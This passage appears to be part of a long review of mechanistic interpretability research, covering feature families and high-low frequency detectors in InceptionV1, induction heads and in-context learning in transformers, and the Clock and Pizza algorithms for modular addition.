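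The weights suggested the latter. The strongest inputs to all fifteen neurons fell into the same two clusters, and wherever one cluster had positive weights, the other had negative ones. The researchers then used matrix factorisation to reduce the inputs to two weighted combinations of neurons, and tested these on artificial patterns. One responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, largely regardless of their angle. One input neuron was a partial exception because it already detected a contrast between textures, but its weights showed that the network used it as another detector of fine texture.

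These detectors appear to help the network find the edges of objects. Of the twenty mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to them, eight detect boundaries of some kind. These boundary detectors generally respond in the same way whichever side has the fine detail, as expected if their function is to detect where one object ends and another begins.

### A catalogue of the first five layers

These case studies cover a few dozen neurons. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines how typical they are by sorting all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families.

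| Layer | Examples of what its neurons detect |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edges at particular angles (Gabor filters), contrasts between colours |
| conv2d1 | Edges regardless of exact position or which side is darker |
| conv2d2 | Lines, corners, tiny curves, simple textures |
| mixed3a | Early curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour, high-low frequency |
| mixed3b | Full curves, spirals, object boundaries, parting fur, crude small heads |

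Many of these detectors can be explained briefly in terms of the layer before. Almost all the large weights into the detector for black-and-white regions are negative and come from neurons that detect colours, so it fires when none of them do. The fur detectors in mixed3b combine simpler fur detectors at angles that converge, like a parting in hair.

The catalogue also has an advantage over automatic labelling, in which a program names each neuron after the labelled object or pattern that best matches its activity. Such a method associated one neuron with cats, while the team interpreted it as detecting whiskers pointing left.

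*An Overview of Early Vision* describes the neuron families as ad hoc and suggests that only some of them reflect real divisions in the network. Researchers studied a few neurons for months and many others for only a few minutes. Some neurons fit no family, especially in mixed3b, which has neurons that seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. The catalogue is broad but shallow evidence for the features claim, which the work on curves supports in depth for one type of feature.

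### The same features in other networks and in animals

The 2020 evidence for universality was mainly that features looked similar across networks. Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from InceptionV1 alongside those from AlexNet, VGG19 and the residual network ResNetV2-50. They had also seen some of these low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and thought similar appearance was not enough, because a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would often fire together though they are different features. A proper test would have to establish that the same features form in several networks and that the same weights connect them.

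*High-Low Frequency Detectors* came closest to that test. The paper reports finding these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network. Factorising the weights behind the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 gave, each time, one component for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns, arranged on opposite sides. This is evidence that a circuit recurs as well as a feature, but it covers only one circuit between neighbouring layers, in networks that all learned to classify photographs.

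The last of three planned articles on curve detectors was supposed to make the equivalent comparison, but it never appeared in the thread. Olah said in 2023 that curve detectors had turned up in every vision model the team had looked at. Some networks trained to play Atari games were an apparent exception to the broader pattern. In the 2020 talk, Olah noted that they seemed to have largely failed to develop meaningful features, and he listed the reason as an open question. Training on varied natural photographs may help make features recognisable.

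Comparisons with animals predate the Circuits thread. Neuroscientists had used a set of 362 simple shapes to study neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes showing the same shapes to AlexNet and finding units that responded to the shapes' contours similarly to V4 neurons. This is evidence for universality, but researchers already knew what to look for. *Zoom In* set a stricter test, finding a feature in artificial networks first and in a brain afterwards. Some neuroscientists had told the team that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

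Ding, Tran and colleagues reported such a result in February 2026 in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to compute twenty images for each neuron that should all excite that neuron strongly while differing from one another as much as possible, and showed images from these sets to the same mice. Averaged over each set, the images excited their target neuron about 75 percent as strongly as its single best image did, compared with the 85 percent the network had predicted.

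In many of the neurons, the window had two parts, one that responded to almost any piece of a certain texture and one that responded only to a fixed pattern. In about 77 percent of a random sample of neurons, the texture part was tuned to finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks. The purpose also appears to be similar. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, explained in Bernstein Network's *How mice see* (2026) that differences in texture or spatial frequency are the signals needed to separate an object from its background.

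This is the most impressive evidence for universality so far, because the search did not assume a two-part window, but it has limits. In the mouse, the coarse side responds to one particular pattern, whereas the detectors in InceptionV1 draw on a general detector of coarse patterns. The finding that nearly all the neurons responded best to boundaries came from running the model, not from recordings. The study compares what the neurons respond to but does not show that mice build them from the same two components, and Ding and colleagues say that other species, such as monkeys, still need testing. The feature may well be universal among systems that have to find objects in natural scenes, but it is still unknown whether the circuit is universal too.

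### The neurons nobody explained

By mid-2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 percent of those in early vision. If early vision means the 1,056 neurons in the catalogue, a little over 2,000 of the understood neurons were in later layers, about a quarter of the neurons there. Polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, were one obstacle.

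Later features are also harder to name. A neuron in mixed4a, the layer after the catalogue ends, looked like a curve detector that also responded at two other angles. Photographs suggested that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. *Curve Detectors* treats how to label it as a judgement call, in a layer where features are shifting from abstract shapes to real-world objects. Drawing test images for such features also takes far more work, although Olah and colleagues thought arguments from the weights would still be easy to apply.

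Understanding a neuron is also not enough to understand its part in a decision. The thread has an article on bands of weights in the final layer, but none that traces every step from an image's pixels to the network labeling it "beagle" rather than "basset hound". Olah said in 2020 that no one understood any non-trivial neural network. He proposed InceptionV1 as the obvious one to try to understand completely, though he was unsure how to define success.

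Later work on AlexNet started from the network's outputs. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes scoring every connection by its contribution to one of the 1,000 category outputs and removing the lowest-scoring ones. A median of 5 percent of the connections was enough to keep 85 percent of the performance on the researchers' measure of how well the pruned circuit could stand in for the original. This narrows the search for an explanation of a whole classification, but researchers would still have to work out what the remaining connections compute.

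## Attention heads in small transformers

The connections an attention head makes between positions change with the text, so they can't be shown in a single picture as the fixed grids of weights in InceptionV1 can. Elhage and colleagues looked for the parts of a head that stay fixed. They left MLP layers out of their toy transformers because they had made little progress in understanding those layers. They also ignored bias terms and the rescaling between layers, mainly to keep the equations short.

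### Where a head looks and what it copies

The formula for an attention head in the background section took the attention shares A<sub>ij</sub> as given. The head computes them with two more weight matrices. W<sub>Q</sub> turns the vector at the current position i into a query, and W<sub>K</sub> turns the vector at each position j up to i into a key. Multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for each position:

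score<sub>ij</sub> = (W<sub>Q</sub> x<sub>i</sub>) · (W<sub>K</sub> x<sub>j</sub>) = x<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> (W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup> W<sub>K</sub>) x<sub>j</sub>

A function called the softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the shares add up to one. A position that scores 3 points higher than another gets about twenty times as much attention. Grouped in the same way, the sum that the head adds to the stream is

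Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> (W<sub>O</sub> W<sub>V</sub>) x<sub>j</sub>

The four matrices appear only in pairs. The product W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>K</sub>, called the query-key circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The product W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub>, called the output-value circuit, determines what it copies from them. Researchers need to interpret these products because a query means little by itself. A compensating change to W<sub>K</sub> can cancel a change to W<sub>Q</sub> and leave every attention score unchanged.

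They can also read the two products separately. If they record a head's attention shares on some text and hold them fixed, an attention-only model becomes a linear function of its tokens, and the output-value products describe everything that is left. (Attribution graphs, a later method for production models, also hold the shares fixed, and therefore leave out why a head looked where it did.)

### From a table of word pairs to skip-trigrams

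The next step is to express these products in terms of tokens. Let t<sub>i</sub> be a vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position i and zeros everywhere else, W<sub>E</sub> the embedding and W<sub>U</sub> the unembedding. A transformer with no layers embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it:

logits<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>U</sub> W<sub>E</sub> t<sub>i</sub>

A zero-layer transformer has no access to earlier tokens. The matrix W<sub>U</sub>W<sub>E</sub> contains a score for every pair of current and next tokens, so at best the model can approximate how likely each token is to follow the current one. Deeper models keep this direct path, which seems to store pairs that general rules of grammar do not cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

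Adding one attention layer adds the output of each head h to the stream. Multiplying everything out gives

logits<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>U</sub> W<sub>E</sub> t<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>h</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sup>h</sup><sub>ij</sub> (W<sub>U</sub> W<sub>O</sub><sup>h</sup> W<sub>V</sub><sup>h</sup> W<sub>E</sub>) t<sub>j</sub>

This is called path expansion, because each term is one complete route from a token to the scores. The matrix in brackets is another table of token pairs, showing how each token, if the head attends to it, affects the score of each possible next token. W<sub>E</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>K</sub>W<sub>E</sub> is also a table, showing how strongly each current token attends to each earlier one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but a reader can look up any entry and see which two tokens it relates.

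Together the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that becomes more likely. For example, "keep … in" makes "mind" more likely, and "Israel … K" makes "nes" more likely because the tokeniser splits "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament, into pieces. Since a head's attention shares add up to one, the strength of a skip-trigram also depends on which other tokens in the text compete for its attention.

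The tables explain some mistakes that would be puzzling from the model's outputs alone. Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key table makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its output-value table makes attention to "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". Neither table has an entry for all three tokens, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found bugs of this kind in the weights, but they did not measure how much the bugs reduced the model's accuracy.

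Most heads in the one-layer model mainly copied tokens. Attending to a token raised that token's score, and the query-key table restricted this to places where the token could plausibly come next. The researchers used eigenvalues to detect copying automatically. When a matrix only stretches or flips a vector, the scaling factor is an eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue in the output-value table means that some mixture of tokens raises its own score. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying. The measure is imperfect because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still cause some tokens to lower their own scores.

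Elhage and colleagues say they understand the one-layer model the way someone might understand a huge database. They know what every entry means and how the model combines the entries, but there are far too many for a person to keep in mind.

### Heads that build on other heads

A second attention layer reads the stream after the first has added its results. With twelve heads in each layer, the path expansion has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through one head in each layer. A path through two heads works like an extra head with its own attention pattern and its own output-value product. Elhage and colleagues removed these two-head paths from the two-layer model they analysed, holding the attention shares fixed, and found that it predicted text almost as well.

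The larger effect was on which tokens the second-layer heads attended to. A first-layer head can change the vectors from which a second-layer head computes its queries (Q-composition) or its keys (K-composition). In this model, one first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, which Elhage and colleagues named induction heads, used its output in their keys. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it.

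In one example, the researchers used the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel as a test text. The phrase "The Dursleys" is four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the model has already processed "The Dursleys had a small son" and is now processing "The Dursleys had everything".

In the first sentence, the previous-token head copies each token's identity one place to the right. The stream at "urs" then also contains the information that "D" came before it, and the stream at "leys" that "urs" came before it. In the second sentence, the induction head's query at each token matches positions immediately after an earlier occurrence of that token.

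| Current token, second sentence | The head searches for | It finds, in the first sentence | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | a token preceded by "The" | D | D |
| D | a token preceded by "D" | urs | urs |
| urs | a token preceded by "urs" | leys | leys |
| leys | a token preceded by "leys" | had | had |
| had | a token preceded by "had" | a | everything |

The head copies what it finds, which improves the model's first four predictions and worsens the fifth. The procedure does not depend on the model having learned the name Dursley.

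In symbols, the important part of the induction head's score is

score<sub>ij</sub> ≈ t<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> W<sub>E</sub><sup>T</sup> W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup> W<sub>K</sub> (W<sub>O</sub><sup>prev</sup> W<sub>V</sub><sup>prev</sup>) W<sub>E</sub> t<sub>j−1</sub>

where "prev" marks the weights of the previous-token head. In a one-layer model this formula would end in t<sub>j</sub>. Here it ends in t<sub>j−1</sub>, so the head compares the current token with the one before the position it might attend to. This is why one ordinary layer is not enough. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) puts it, the token to be copied and the current token initially have no information in common.

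Elhage and colleagues tested this account in two ways. First, they gave the model random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language is useless, and the heads still attended to the correct places. Second, they checked the weights. If the account is right, an induction head's output-value product should copy tokens and the matrix in the formula above should match each token with itself, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was true of all the induction heads.

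The researchers later found a bug in their software that had hidden some of the composition in this model. In the corrected figure, two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This could help the model predict the end of "The Dursleys". The paragraph also mentions "Mrs Dursley", and if the tokeniser splits that name into "D", "urs" and "ley", a search for tokens preceded by "urs" finds both "ley" and "leys". A head that matches further back can distinguish the ending that followed "The" from the other one.

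### A sudden change during training

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads, which form a copying circuit in toy models, might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use what is in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

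"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training, from small ones with one to six layers, with and without MLP layers, to full-scale models with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Reading the weights of the large models was too difficult, so the paper defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous copy of the current token, and raise that token's score as the next prediction. Heads with different mechanisms can meet this definition. GPT-2 showed signs of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

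In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Before this, the models predicted the 500th token of a text less than 0.15 nats better than the 50th, and afterward about 0.4 nats better. (Nats measure prediction error, and a gain of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average.) Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change produced a visible bump in the overall training curve. The models became better at predicting the "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" in the text.

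Olsson and colleagues put forward six lines of evidence and graded each one. These are their grades for the strong claim, that induction heads do most of the in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads form when in-context learning jumps | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture moves both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
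| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
| The same heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility only |
| The mechanism is known from the weights | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones on every measure | – | – | Analogy only |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, as strong and causal in small models, both with and without MLP layers. It rates the evidence in large models as medium and partly correlational.

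The second line of evidence came from a small change to the architecture. The researchers let each head blend the key at every position with the key from the position before:

k<sub>j</sub> → σ k<sub>j</sub> + (1 − σ) k<sub>j−1</sub>

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This change makes the previous-token head unnecessary, so a single layer should be able to do induction. One-layer models with the change made the jump, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models made it earlier. This is good evidence that induction is enough to cause the jump, but it does not rule out other mechanisms in models with the capacity for them.

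Ablation gave the clearest result, showing that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues think this is because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context.

The researchers had no ablations for the full-scale models, and only about 15 snapshots of each over training, compared with 200 for each small model. They also noted that the jump might instead be the moment when a model first learns to combine layers, in which case induction heads would appear at the same time as other useful circuits that nobody had identified.

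### How much in-context learning do these heads explain?

Many people instead use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is learning a task from a few examples. For example, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should answer "Cairo". Copying cannot solve this task when the answer isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues knew of both meanings and chose the drop in prediction error because it did not depend on a choice of tasks.

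Early ablations seemed to show that induction heads mattered for few-shot learning. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compared removing the top 1 or 3 percent of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B with removing heads at random. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) accept that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy, but argue that researchers running such experiments attributed the effect to the wrong heads.

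One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output seems to encode which task the examples demonstrate, in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts with correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, replaced the head's output with the average, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

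The top 2 percent of heads by induction score hardly overlapped with the top 2 percent by function-vector score, and in seven of the models they did not overlap at all. But the two scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head ranked higher on induction than about 90 percent of heads, and vice versa, so an experiment that removes many induction heads is likely to also remove some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as it did after removing random heads. Accuracy still fell sharply when they removed function-vector heads but spared the top induction heads.

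The result was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The two papers therefore conflict less than they first appear to, since their disagreement is largely due to different definitions of in-context learning and a confound that the earlier ablations had not controlled for.

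Induction heads might still be a necessary stage in training. In the Pythia models, a series with published training checkpoints, induction heads appeared after around 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after around 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed the other way. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex one.

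Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the importance of this stage by training a model in a way that rewarded copying much less. They excluded from the training loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the text, which removed almost a third of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, their billion-parameter model could continue a repeated random sequence 13 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a normal model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, copied as well as the normal one.

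The model trained without copying never went through the sudden change. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80 percent on attending to the right place, compared with 12 in the normal model. Yet on 34 tasks like the one about capitals, it was right 19.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.6 percent for the normal model. When the researchers made sure the answer did not appear among the examples, it did better than the normal model, scoring 22.1 percent to the normal model's 15.1 percent. It also developed function-vector heads, which still mattered for these tasks.

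This is strong evidence that models can learn from examples without first going through the sudden change. It is weaker evidence that induction plays no part in developing that ability, since some induction remained. Both models also had low accuracy on many tasks, and the main comparison uses one training run of each, though a larger pair of models and two further runs showed similar trends.

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it was built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared a standard 3-billion-parameter model with a grown model, which had duplicated its layers during training, and a looped model, which applied some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for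 the gain from a longer context. But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads for both than the standard model did. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads were descended from two heads in the original four-layer network.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives models a built-in component for copying. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models copied random sequences better than standard models and learned 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the standard models. These results suggest that the main job of induction heads is copying, and that they explain much of the benefit of a long context because so much text repeats itself. The results do not support the claim that large models use induction heads to learn new tasks from a prompt.

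### What changes in larger models

Some induction heads in larger models do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed their test on random sequences and also helped to translate between English, French and German, by attending to the word in an earlier sentence that should be translated next. In lists where a month and an animal were labeled 0, a month and a fruit 1, and so on, another head gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type, often skipping lines that shared a word but had the wrong pattern. The researchers suspected that these heads apply the same search to features more abstract than single tokens, but could not confirm this from the weights. If they are right, removing an induction head from a large model disables more than literal copying, and an ablation cannot separate the effects of losing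 copying from those of losing the head's other functions.

Induction heads also share work with each other and depend on other kinds of head. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing a single induction head from Llama-3.1-8B had very little effect on tasks that involve patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without separate "context matching" heads, induction heads became worse at learning which tokens follow which.

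This algebra does not extend to the MLP layers. Once the attention shares are fixed, a path through attention heads is a chain of matrix products. A neuron's activation function is nonlinear, so a path through a neuron cannot be reduced to matrix products or a table of token pairs. Researchers would have to work out what each neuron represents, as they did in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues had little success with this and suspected that superposition was the reason. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in small open models, removing the MLP layer next to the strongest induction head reduced in-context copying at least as much as removing the head.

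MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads read from MLP layers or write to them.

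## A small network explained in full: modular addition

The MLP layers that Elhage and colleagues set aside are easier to study in a network with a single, exactly defined task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. No other trained network has come closer to a complete explanation.

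The input has three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of a and b. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of them and tested it on the rest. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, it had memorised those pairs but did badly on the others. Around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

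### Adding on a circle

The network had learned to add numbers by adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The angles add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is the position of 3.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

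cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 7 and 8 on the clock, these give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90°. Finally, the output weights compare the result with every possible answer c:

score(c) = Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub> cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a+b−c))

Here α<sub>k</sub> is the strength of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

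A single frequency would be enough to rank the correct answer first, but only by a small margin. On the clock, 2 and 4 score 0.87 when the answer is 3. Suppose we add a second frequency, 5, at which each hour is 150° instead of 30°:

| Candidate answer | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 12 or 6 | 11 or 7 | 10 or 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
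| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The margin over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers on the circle, the problem is worse. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990.

### The evidence for the algorithm

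Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the embedding made significant use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, five of which mattered later in the network. The weights from the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

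The activations matched too. Along each of those ten directions, the cosine or sine of w(a+b) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the neurons' combined output. The formula for the scores, which has five fitted strengths, explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's more than 1.4 million actual scores.

The researchers then tested the account with ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's loss, its prediction error, much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 percent, presumably because the rest was noise. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies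 differed.

### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network, using two measures. Restricted loss is the error when only the five key frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorization.

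Both measures changed long before the network's accuracy on new pairs did. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The algorithm was forming, but memorised answers still interfered with it. The sudden improvement came between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost its memorised answers. Weight decay appears to be the cause, because it keeps shrinking all the weights during training and so favours a solution that needs smaller ones. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

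According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. From this they correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too little data.

These results are good evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can follow gradual changes inside a network. However, Nanda and colleagues used the finished network to work out which frequencies to track, and they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

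### Clock or pizza?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the network could lead to what looked like a different algorithm. They named the procedure described above "the Clock". It has to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b, and attention can help with this because a head multiplies what it copies by its attention shares. Zhong and colleagues trained some networks, modulo 59, with fixed attention shares, so the heads in these networks could only add.

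Such a network can average the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 7 and 8 is at 225°, and the point halfway between 1 and 2 is at 45°. Both pairs add up to 3, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the wedges around these lines look like slices of pizza. The MLP layer then doubles the angle, which turns both 225° and 45° into 90°, the position of 3.

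This Pizza algorithm has a weak spot. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, which have a different sum. The score for each frequency therefore includes an extra factor, which shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in a network with constant attention, this formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. That circle alone gave the right answer for only 33 percent of pairs, but three circles together, each weak on different pairs, gave it for 91 percent.

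The researchers then varied the attention gradually from constant to normal, and the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Many networks used neither algorithm. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34 percent of one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, compared with between 6 and 12 percent of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left those algorithms largely unexplained.

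Later work suggests that the Clock and the Pizza are less different than they seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the inputs to the neurons in hundreds of networks of both kinds. In both, the inputs to the neurons for one frequency formed a flat disc, as expected for the Pizza, even in a Clock network that Zhong's group had published. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally. But all their networks used modulus 59, so the comparison did not include Nanda's original network. They also compared the neurons' inputs, whereas Nanda and colleagues had found the products of sines and cosines in the neurons' outputs. Both findings can be true if the neurons do much of the multiplying.

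*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description that covers both algorithms. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine its position on a 12-hour clock. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so each frequency instead narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the network combines several of these sets. This explains why so few frequencies are enough. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and networks trained on a wide range of moduli fitted this prediction well.

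Whether two networks run "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. The scores that Zhong and colleagues measured differed between the two kinds of network, and a description general enough to cover both omits that difference.

### How the neurons multiply

Nanda and colleagues knew the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons computed the outputs from the inputs. It is not obvious how ReLU neurons could multiply. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied networks with constant attention and worked out how a whole layer of ReLU neurons can do it.

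Each neuron responds to a wave with its own starting angle, or phase, φ. Its effect on the scores is also a wave, with phase 2φ. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve by adding up many thin rectangles. The exact area, leaving aside the Pizza's extra factor, is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

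with φ running once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons' sum differed from the exact area by 3 to 5 percent.

They also explained why the scores of this supposed Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. Most neurons also responded weakly to twice their main frequency. Doubling the frequency moves numbers that were opposite each other on the circle to the same point, so this second response compensates for the Pizza method's weakness on those pairs.

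*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler network, without attention, trained on addition modulo 23, and describes its neurons as voting. Each neuron's output contains the correct wave plus errors that depend on its phase. Most of the errors cancel when the phases are evenly spread, but some remain even in the ideal case. For 7 + 8, the highest peak is at the correct answer, 15, but there are also peaks half as high at 14 and 16 (twice 7 and twice 8).

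Once the network was trained, the same group replaced the ReLU function with the absolute value or the square of the total, and the network still got every answer right. When they used the total itself or its cube, accuracy fell to about 4 percent, no better than guessing. The network therefore needs a function that treats positive and negative totals at least partly alike, as squaring does.

He and colleagues also explain why each neuron settles on a single frequency. A neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts strongest, with its input and output phases best matched, grows fastest and comes to dominate the others. Their proofs mostly assume small initial weights and a squaring activation function, but trained ReLU networks showed the same pattern.

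### The dispute over other groups

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another group is S<sub>5</sub>, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the order of two rearrangements can change the result. If researchers understood how networks do modular addition, they might be able to predict how networks learn other groups.

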